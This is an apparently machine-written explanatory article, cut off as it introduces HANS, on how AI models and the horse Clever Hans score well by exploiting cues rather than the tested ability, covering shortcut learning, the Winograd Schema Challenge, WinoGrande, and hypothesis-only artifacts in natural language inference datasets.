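# Right for the Wrong Reasons in Machine Common Sense and Other AI Reasoning Tasks

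## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

An AI system is right for the wrong reasons when it gives correct answers by relying on something other than the ability the test was meant to measure. For example, if the right answers in a reading test tend to contain certain words, a program can score well by choosing answers with those words, without understanding the passage. The phrase is familiar in AI research from the title of a 2019 paper by Tom McCoy and colleagues on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the problem is older than computers, and the best-known case is a horse that drew crowds in Berlin in 1904.

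### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who exhibited him daily in a courtyard and never charged a fee. *Clever Hans* (1911), by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who eventually explained the performance, describes many of the horse's feats. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and pick out the note that spoiled a chord, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud was the obvious suspicion, but Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, and a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for the usual trainers' signals and found none.

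Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. He held up numbered cards so that only Hans could see the numbers. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame a bad result on a tired or stubborn horse. Then he put large blinders on Hans and varied whether the horse could see the questioner.

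| Task | Condition | Tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Questioner knows the answer | 42 | 98% |
| Reading numerals | Questioner does not know | 49 | 8% |
| Adding two numbers | Questioner knows the answer | 31 | 94% |
| Adding two numbers | Questioner does not know | 31 | 10% |
| Tapping a number, with blinders | Hans sees the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Tapping a number, with blinders | Hans does not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |

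The blinders had to be big because, in 39 of 108 tests with the smaller ones von Osten first supplied, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of these doubtful cases right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which would put Hans's success rate without sight at about 53% and make it look as though he hardly needed his eyes.

Hans was watching people's posture. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at his hoof, and he started tapping. When the count reached the number they were waiting for, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. Hans also tapped faster for large numbers because the questioner leaned further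 forward, though admirers took the speed for a sign of intelligence.

Hans's admirers had noticed that he did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. They explained this by saying that the horse sensed the person's ignorance and lost respect for them. Hans could read movements that a circus manager had missed, from up to three and a half metres away, but this remarkable ability had nothing to do with arithmetic.

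### Cues, shortcuts and how models come to use them

A *cue* is a feature of a question or its setting that makes it possible to predict the right answer without the ability being tested. For Hans, the cue was the movement of the questioner's head. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue, such as "tap until the head comes up". It works on the usual test but fails once somebody removes or reverses the cue. The *intended rule* is the method the test's makers had in mind, which in this case was adding the numbers. Researchers disagree about when an unintended rule counts as wrong. With AI systems, the cue is often in the questions themselves because of how people wrote or collected them. Such a cue is called an *artifact*.

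A machine can learn a shortcut without anyone teaching it one. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains many adjustable values. Training adjusts these values until the network's outputs match the right answers for a set of examples. This procedure doesn't specify the intended rule, so the network can learn any rule that gives the right answers on those examples, and there are usually several.

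As a small demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Such pictures can be sorted in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People go by shape, but the network went by position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout and dropped to random guessing when position no longer matched the category. Three of the researchers later wrote for general readers in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that position and shape are equally valid solutions in training, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

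An ordinary test could not have exposed this. The standard practice is to split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test questions are new to the model but share the cues of the training data. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can learn to detect grass, and another million photographs would mostly have grass in them too. A network's design also affects which shortcut it takes. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position in the star-and-moon task.

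Geirhos and colleagues caution against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain the result. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903. It seems sensible as a default, but it does not settle whether a particular model took the shortcut. For language models, that is often harder to find out than whether a shortcut would be enough.

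A *language model* is a program that learns from very large amounts of text, typically by predicting words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this first and most expensive stage pre-training, and the refinement that follows it post-training. One post-training technique is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples of one task. Around 2019, researchers commonly fine-tuned a model on thousands of questions from a dataset and then tested it on the rest, so the model could easily learn that dataset's artifacts. Researchers mostly test newer models without this fine-tuning. Many of these models first write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps leading to the final answer, and a model trained to do this at length is a *reasoning model*. The chain of thought may not show what actually determined the answer.

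Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for word cues in nineteen multiple-choice tests that researchers use on language models. They trained very simple classifiers that used little more than the words and word pairs in each question and could not reason about them. The classifiers predicted the right answers well on several of the tests and did no better than chance on others. The team then checked whether 44 language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. Some did, as one would expect if they were using the same cues, but others did not, and the team calls its evidence inconclusive. A cue in a test therefore means that a high score *could* come from a shortcut, but finding out whether it did takes another experiment.

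### A toy quiz and three kinds of test

Suppose every question in a quiz has two possible answers, and the longer answer is right 70% of the time. This can easily happen by accident, because people word the right answer carefully and write the wrong one quickly. A rule that always picks the longer answer scores 70% without using the questions at all. If someone writes new questions in which the shorter answer is right 70% of the time, the same rule scores 30%. If long and short answers are right equally often, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

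Real systems are likely to mix knowledge with cues. For example, a system might have the knowledge to answer half of the questions with long correct answers and half of those with short ones, and choose by length on the rest. It would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%, on the original quiz. The table compares this system with one that always chooses by length and one that has the same knowledge but guesses at random on the rest.

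| System | Original quiz | Cue balanced | Cue reversed | Original quiz, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 70% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Knows half, guesses the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Knows half, goes by length for the rest | 85% | 75% | 65% | 70% |

On the original quiz, a system that knows nothing comes within five points of one that knows half the answers.

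The columns with the balanced and the reversed cue are both examples of a *shifted test*, a check on new questions in which the cue no longer goes with the right answer. Its weakness is that somebody has to suspect the cue first. Length is a reasonable cue to suspect. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that the right answer was the single longest option in over 55% of its questions, compared with an expected 25%. Absolute words such as "always" appeared 49 times in the answer options, every time in a wrong one. Lengthening 136 wrong answers reduced the share of questions where the right answer was longest to 43.2%, so picking the longest option still works much better than guessing at random. The paper argues that comparisons between models remain valid because the cue is the same for all of them, but that only follows if all the models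 rely on it equally.

Some models do rely on answer length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) includes a test, for models that take images as well as text, in which the right answer is short and the wrong ones are longer. When the options were hard to tell apart, length often influenced the choice more than the picture did. In one model, the preference for the long wrong answer was close to zero in the early layers and appeared in the middle ones, well before the model's answer was settled.

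A *partial-input test* hides a necessary part of the question, so a score above chance means that the remaining part contains a cue. In the toy quiz, the tester would show only the two answers. The length rule would still score 70%, while a system that needs the question would fall to 50%. The test takes little work because nobody has to write new questions or guess what the cue is.

The result is harder to interpret with recent models. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed twelve language models only the answer options, and all twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science quiz (unrelated to the grid puzzles of the same name) where guessing gives about 25%. Some of this success plainly came from a shortcut. For a question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, a model picked "car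 engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

But the chains of thought more often described a cleverer strategy, in which the models inferred the missing question and then answered it. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the question is probably about recycling, an inference that uses real knowledge about the world. Balepur and colleagues found that when models tried to infer the question on ARC, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time if they got the answer right and 9% if they got it wrong. They rightly treat chains of thought as only soft evidence, but the results suggest that models don't always use a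 shortcut when they succeed without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* therefore flags a question only if models answer it correctly from the options alone *and* guess the wrong question.

The third check is the *paired test*, which scores a question together with a minimally edited twin that has a different right answer. For example, one question asks which floats in water, "a cork" or "a bolt from an old steel ship", and its twin asks which sinks. The length rule picks the bolt both times, so it gets one of the two right. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, the rule scores zero, and random guessing scores 25% on average. The tester does not need to know that length was the cue, because any cue in the options alone is the same for both questions and cannot help with both. The test does not remove cues in the edited word. "Floats" is associated with "cork" and "sinks" with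 "steel", so a system that had learned only word associations could pass this pair without any understanding of how objects behave in water.

### Why common sense is easy to imitate

That weakness matters a great deal for *machine common sense*, a machine's grasp of the everyday knowledge about objects, people and causes that speakers leave unstated. The *Machine Common Sense* programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, divides this knowledge into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the common facts that an average adult knows. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) gives the example "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". Listeners know without being told that the speaker was flying, not the canyon.

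Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as common sense. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) collects their definitions. Ernest Davis, who has surveyed the tests in this area, excludes what schools explicitly teach, whereas the makers of CommonsenseQA, a popular test, include scientific facts in the background knowledge that people draw on. The difference hardly matters for most test questions, such as whether an elephant will fit through a doorway.

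A language model can reach many of these answers by a shortcut, associating words such as "cork" and "floats", because words that belong together in the world also tend to occur together in text. Gunning describes how networks turn such patterns into *word embeddings*, lists of numbers in which words with similar meanings lie close to each other. The shortcut is imperfect because people rarely write down the obvious and write more about what is unusual. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) discusses this as *reporting bias*. A model that only memorised which words occur near each other would get a skewed picture of the world, and earlier studies had found that smaller models made the skew worse. Liu and colleagues asked larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and their results suggest that very large models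 overcome some of it.

Word association is therefore a shortcut that improves as models grow, and it gives the right answer to many everyday questions. To distinguish it from common sense, a test needs questions whose wording does not favour either answer.

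## The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test built from such questions to rule out programs that only look intelligent. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) asks what we learn when a program produces a good "semblance" of intelligent behaviour by "cheap tricks". He thinks AI researchers should study the behaviour itself and what it depends on, rather than settle for a good imitation. He rejects both the idea that intelligence is itself a bag of tricks and the idea that behaviour is a poor guide to it.

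Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. A machine passes the Turing Test if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that a machine has to deceive people to pass, for example by making up a height and parents. Conversation also leaves a lot of room for evasion. ELIZA, a program from 1966, persuaded some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist can say little beyond encouraging the patient to go on. Programs in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing Test, filled their five-minute conversations with jokes, puns and prepared small talk, and avoided direct answers. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted short questions with one right answer that any English-speaking adult would find obvious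 and a computer could mark.

### One changed word

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how containers work. Every schema names two parties of the same kind, such as two women or two objects, and then uses a pronoun that could refer to either. Changing one word or short phrase, called the *special word*, must change which one the pronoun refers to and still leave a sensible sentence. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators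 a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence.

The organisers pick one sentence of each pair at random, and a program taking the test sees only that one. A program that always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" for both trophy sentences, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Its expected score is therefore 50%, the same as guessing. This is true of any rule that ignores the special word, as with the paired questions in the toy quiz. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, calls the format a "crutch" for the people who write the schemas, since it lets them be fairly sure that easy methods won't work.

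Even when a schema has a twin, the special word itself can reveal the answer, as it did in the pair about the cork and the bolt. Levesque and colleagues therefore barred two kinds of schema. An example of the first is "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can match the words and ignore the rest of the sentence. An example of the second is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternative. Both vehicles can go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" occur together so often in text that a program could answer by counting. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solved this. They wanted every schema to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of English text would not give the answer away.

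A schema can also fail because the answer is not obvious enough. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" refers to Bill. If "jealous" is changed to "pleased," "he" could refer to either of them.

These rules together make schemas hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at a steady three an hour. Many promising ideas failed. "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" seemed to work when paired with a version ending in "worthless", but "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book", and the writers could not fix this. The standard version of the test has 273 sentences.

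### Early warnings and a quick defeat

Several researchers predicted that someone would solve the schemas without solving common sense. On 5 February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, emailed Davis that the challenge would lead "very smart engineering types" to look for clever tricks that worked on this one narrow kind of sentence. In April, Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers.

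Davis took the possibility of tricks seriously but thought they were unlikely to work. One such trick would be to write a separate rule for each schema, if the number of possible schemas turned out to be limited. He opposed asking programs to explain their answers, because people find it hard to explain something obvious and a program could probably fake an explanation more easily than it could find the answer. If tricks did become a problem, he preferred to mix in an equal number of hard pronouns from ordinary text, so that a trick that worked only on schemas would score at most 75%. He also wrote that if statistical methods were enough to work out pronouns, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence generally.

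According to the organisers' website, Commonsense Reasoning, the only contest took place in 2016, with a $25,000 prize from the software company Nuance. The qualifying round used sixty pronoun questions from published texts. These were not schemas and had no twins. Six systems entered, the best scored 58%, and none did much better than chance. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for examples that had already been published, which did not help with new ones.

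In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% accuracy on the 273 sentences by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on other pronoun questions. Kocijan was a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted. In November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% by fine-tuning a similar model, RoBERTa, on *WinoGrande*, their own collection of about 44,000 questions in the same style. In 2015, Bender had measured human accuracy at 92.1% on 143 of the original schemas.

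Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, agreed with the critics in 2022 that success on the schemas does not demonstrate common sense. One reason is that the schemas cover too little. Only one involves reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. The designers also admit they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine would have to do the same. Even a model that has learned how size matters for the trophy sentence may be unable to use that knowledge for other tasks, such as planning how to load a container.

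I find this verdict convincing as far as it goes.

 

It rests mainly on the absurd mistakes that AI systems of the time made elsewhere. Those mistakes show that a high score on schemas doesn't guarantee general common sense, but they don't show how the models got the schemas right. A model could have real knowledge about sizes and containers, use it to resolve pronouns, and still lack most of what people know. Two teams tested directly whether the models used cues instead.

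### Answering by association

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) checked whether the schemas were Google-proof. They found that in 37 of the 273 sentences, the words around the pronoun clearly favoured one candidate. In one of these, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees.

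The team also built a paired test by swapping the two candidates in the 131 sentences that still made sense afterward. For example, if Emma keeps the ball although she sees that Janie is open, "she" refers to Emma. After the swap, it refers to Janie. A program that relies on the names themselves gives the same answer both times.

The language models in the study had no special training on schemas. The researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the version to which the model assigned the higher probability. Knowledge Hunter, an older kind of program, looked for evidence with a search engine and did not use the candidates' names, so swapping them could not affect its answers.

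| System | 37 associative sentences | All other sentences | 131 sentences before swap | Same sentences after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 small language models combined | 83.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2, largest version tested | 91.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Knowledge Hunter | 50.0% | 58.3% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

The language models were clearly using associations. The combined models also changed their answer after only 44% of swaps, when they should have changed it every time. But 37 sentences cannot raise a score much. A program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, which would have been respectable in 2018 but is far below the 90.1% reached in 2019.

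### Scoring the twins together

Annotators can find only the associations that people notice, so *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a trained model to look for cues. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande, as Sakaguchi's team had done, and changed the test in two ways.

The first change was to give credit only when the model got both twins right. Their formula for the score of a group of closely related questions is

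groupScore(xᵢ) = minⱼ f(xᵢⱼ)

where xᵢ is the group, xᵢⱼ is one question in it, and f is the ordinary score for one question, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group gets the score of its worst answer. For a pair of twins, this lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%, as in the toy quiz.

The other change was a partial-input test. In one version, the researchers deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other, they kept only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

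| What RoBERTa read | Original schemas, singly | Original schemas, in pairs | WinoGrande, singly | WinoGrande, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Ordinary mistakes would produce almost the same fall as the one from 89.7% to 79.4%, so the fall need not be a penalty for using cues. If a system gets 89.7% of sentences right and its errors are scattered at random, it gets both twins right 0.897 × 0.897, or 80.5%, of the time. The pair score is more useful for ruling out rules that ignore the special word. Such rules could not have got even one pair right, so they cannot explain the 79.4%.

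The results on the damaged sentences are better evidence of cues. The score of 64.9% matches what a model would get with a reliable cue for about 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest. That is a substantial flaw in a test whose writers worked hard to avoid cues, though the score on whole sentences is still 25 points higher.

Models may solve some damaged sentences by guessing what is missing rather than by using cues. Elazar and colleagues call these inputs nonsensical and expect people to fail on them, but a person choosing between a trophy and a suitcase could guess which one "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Balepur and colleagues found models filling in missing questions in much the same way. Models may also remember the original sentences. RoBERTa got both trophy sentences right in both damaged versions, and Elazar and colleagues found that sentence on several websites,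 two of them in a web archive that probably supplied some of the model's training text.

How much RoBERTa used cues also depended on the fine-tuning method. With a different method, it got 80.9% of the original pairs right, slightly more than before, but its pair scores on the damaged sentences fell to 29.8% and 22.3%, close to chance. It apparently did not need those cues to do well on the original pairs.

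### Did the models learn common sense from the training questions?

Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the progress came from supervised training, in this case fine-tuning on thousands of questions with their answers. They argue that this is a poor way to acquire common sense because there are far too many facts to cover. For example, a WinoGrande question about a steel property and a wooden one might teach a model that steel is hard, which helps with an original schema about a steel ball crashing through a table, but it would teach the model nothing about styrofoam.

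The researchers tested the models *zero-shot*, without any fine-tuning on the task, to find out what they already knew. They replaced the pronoun with the right candidate and hid the special word. For example, the model had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___". The twin sentence ended with "because the brown suitcase is too ___". None of the six models got 25% of the WinoGrande pairs right, and according to the paper's abstract, popular models "perform randomly" under this stricter scoring.

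On the original schemas, however, ALBERT-xxlarge got 57.6% of pairs right and the larger RoBERTa 47.8%, both far above chance. Without the 37 associative sentences, the models still got 54.8% and 42.5%. The researchers gave more weight to WinoGrande because it contains fewer artifacts.

But the WinoGrande results don't look random either. RoBERTa got 54.9% of single sentences right but only 12.5% of pairs, half of what guessing would give. These figures imply that it got exactly one sentence right in about 85% of pairs and neither in about 3%. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same word for both candidates, such as "large" for both the trophy and the suitcase, which random guessing would do only half the time. The model apparently strongly favored one of the two words, perhaps because it was more common. When its choice did depend on the candidate, it was right about four times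 out of five. This involves only a couple of dozen pairs, but it suggests that the method hid some of the model's knowledge.

Elazar and colleagues checked whether their version of the task was harder than the usual one. After fine-tuning on each version, RoBERTa got 65.0% of pairs right on theirs and 55.9% on the usual one, so they considered theirs easier. However, fine-tuning could remove this sort of preference for one word, so the check is weak evidence about models that haven't been fine-tuned.

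Their experiments with different amounts of training had mixed results. ALBERT got 17% of WinoGrande pairs right with no training questions, 53% with 2,000 and 64% with 16,000. It probably learned from the first 2,000 questions how to use knowledge it already had, a possibility the researchers raise. So few questions seem unlikely to have taught it that much about the world. RoBERTa's results fit their conclusion better, because it made no progress with the first 2,000 questions and needed about 10,000 to reach 52%. Fine-tuning was clearly necessary for the record scores of 2019, but the models did not necessarily get their common sense from it.

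### WinoGrande, memorised schemas and newer models

WinoGrande was meant to be harder to cheat on.

 

Sakaguchi's team paid crowd workers to write the questions and told them to avoid word associations. They then ran AfLite, a filter that discards questions which simple classifiers can answer. RoBERTa's scores of about 53% on the damaged sentences suggest that the filter removed many cues, but it often discarded one twin and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions have no twin, so they lack the main protection of the original design. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the full set that Elazar's team used and 71.5% on the questions that still had twins, which suggests that those without twins are easier.

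Some of the questions are also bad. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated the 1,767 test questions by hand and found that 89 were ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. A perfect reader would therefore score between 95% and 97.5%. They also found that machine translation can create new artifacts. One question asks whether beans or meat made a girl full. In the Estonian machine translation, the verb was singular and so fitted only "meat", the right answer.

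Models have nevertheless come close to the human score of 94%. The best model scored 79.1% when WinoGrande came out, and UNICORN, a later model fine-tuned on several common-sense datasets, reached 91.2%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt. High scores therefore no longer require thousands of training questions, which weakens supervised training as a general explanation for them.

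Memorisation could be another explanation, at least for the original schemas. Levesque and colleagues had called them Google-proof because they assumed nobody would post the answers online, but they put more than 100 schemas on the web themselves. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original questions. Memorisation probably does not explain the breakthrough of 2019, however, because RoBERTa scored 89.0% that June on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from unpublished schemas.

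Gevers and colleagues tested for memorisation by paraphrasing questions so that the blank came at the end. For example, the trophy sentence might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". They paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions, whose answers are public, and samples of 100 from the original schemas and from WinoGrande's test questions, whose answers are private. The table gives accuracy before and after paraphrasing for four of the models.

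| Model | WinoGrande, public answers | WinoGrande, private answers | Original schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| LLaMA 1 30B | 76% → 64% | 74% → 62% | 92% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

Scores fell most on the original schemas, as one would expect if the models had memorised them. Memorisation seems to matter little on WinoGrande. Pythia's training text contained none of its validation questions, but Pythia's score on them still fell by 11 points. LLaMA 1's training text contained 22 of them, but the LLaMA 1 models did not do significantly better on those than on the rest.

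Gevers and colleagues suggest that the models rely on artifacts, but they changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original sentences, they filled in each candidate and compared how probable the model found the words after it. In the paraphrases nothing comes after the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model might then prefer "suitcase" to "trophy" just because it is a more common word, the same kind of problem that affected the zero-shot test of Elazar and colleagues. Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects, and they plan to test paraphrases that leave the blank where it was. Their models are also much weaker than today's best, which can be tested without comparing probabilities because they can answer a paraphrased question in words.

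## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Davis wrote about three Winograd schemas an hour, far too slow a pace to produce enough to train a neural network. For *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, researchers built datasets with hundreds of thousands of questions by paying crowd workers to write them. The workers left so many cues to the answers that a simple program could correctly answer two thirds of the questions in the first of these large datasets after reading only one of the two sentences.

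Each question has a *premise*, which the reader accepts as true, and a *hypothesis*. The answer is *entailment* if a person would conclude from the premise that the hypothesis is true, *contradiction* if they would conclude that it is false, and *neutral* if they could conclude neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be running for some other reason. Such questions often require common sense as well as grammar, since a reader can't learn from grammar that fields are outdoors.

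The two largest datasets are SNLI, from 2015, with about 570,000 questions, and MNLI, with about 433,000. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MNLI's come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. For both, a worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. The answers are therefore about equally common, and guessing gets about a third of the questions right.

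### Answering without the premise

Two teams independently applied a partial-input test by hiding the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets.

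| Dataset | Always giving the most common answer | Word classifier, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The cues came from the quick methods workers used to write three sentences about each caption. The easiest way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that they are asleep or that nobody is there. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak's team counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

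For a neutral hypothesis, workers tended to add a detail or a reason, so "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" are clues to that answer. Neutral hypotheses are also longer, with a median of nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. For an entailment, workers replaced something specific with something general, such as a guitar with an "instrument". The example about the two dogs, which comes from the SNLI guidelines, contains "animals", "outdoors" and a reason for running. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers copied some of these patterns from the guidelines.

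A network can score high without the premise by using knowledge about the world, not only by exploiting artifacts. In one of Poliak's datasets, many hypotheses state that somebody or something was sentient during an event. The network correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign". That takes knowledge about the world, but not the inference that the dataset was meant to test. The network scored 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result for a system that read both sentences. In another dataset, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often left ungrammatical sentences. The network apparently learned to label these "not entailed" because of their grammar.

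On another of the ten datasets, which consisted of pronoun questions in the style of Winograd schemas, the network scored 49.95%, no better than chance. This is encouraging for Levesque's design, but the dataset had only about 3,400 questions, and a network with so little to learn from could easily miss a cue.

Gururangan and colleagues also looked for signs that models given both sentences used the cues. They called a test question "easy" if their word classifier had answered it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "hard" if it had not. The best of three models given both sentences got 93.4% of the easy SNLI questions right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The team concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored zero on the hard questions. Some of those questions were probably also difficult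 for other reasons, such as a debatable right answer.

### Being able to ignore the premise

A more direct check is to change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) begins with a thought experiment. Someone who had to learn the task with every premise hidden would have to learn the cues in the hypotheses, but if they could see the premises, they might learn to do the task properly even though the cues were still there. A hypothesis-only score comes from a model trained without premises, so it can't show what a model trained with them has learned.

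Their experiment used RoBERTa, which got 70% of SNLI questions right from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They picked questions that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word classifier had answered correctly, and so were likely to contain cues. They then rewrote each premise by hand to make a different answer correct, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis was a contradiction. In the new premise, she is sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is an entailment, and any cue in its wording now points to the wrong answer.

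| Original answer | New answer: entailment | New answer: neutral | New answer: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Each percentage is RoBERTa's accuracy on 50 rewritten questions, and the average is 73%. A word classifier that read both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa was using the premise most of the time, but the 42% is a large exception that the paper's title doesn't reflect. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain invented details, and RoBERTa may have kept treating those details as evidence for "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later extended the method to more tasks and datasets and found that some models still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and data.

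Srikanth and Rudinger recommend treating a high hypothesis-only score as a warning that a model *might* be ignoring the premise. That seems right, and it applies equally to the damaged Winograd sentences in Elazar and colleagues' experiments.

### HANS and the three heuristics

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a cue that depends on comparing the two sentences, and the obvious one is shared words. Workers often wrote an entailment by deleting words from the premise, so a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words is usually an entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a shifted test for this cue called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics.

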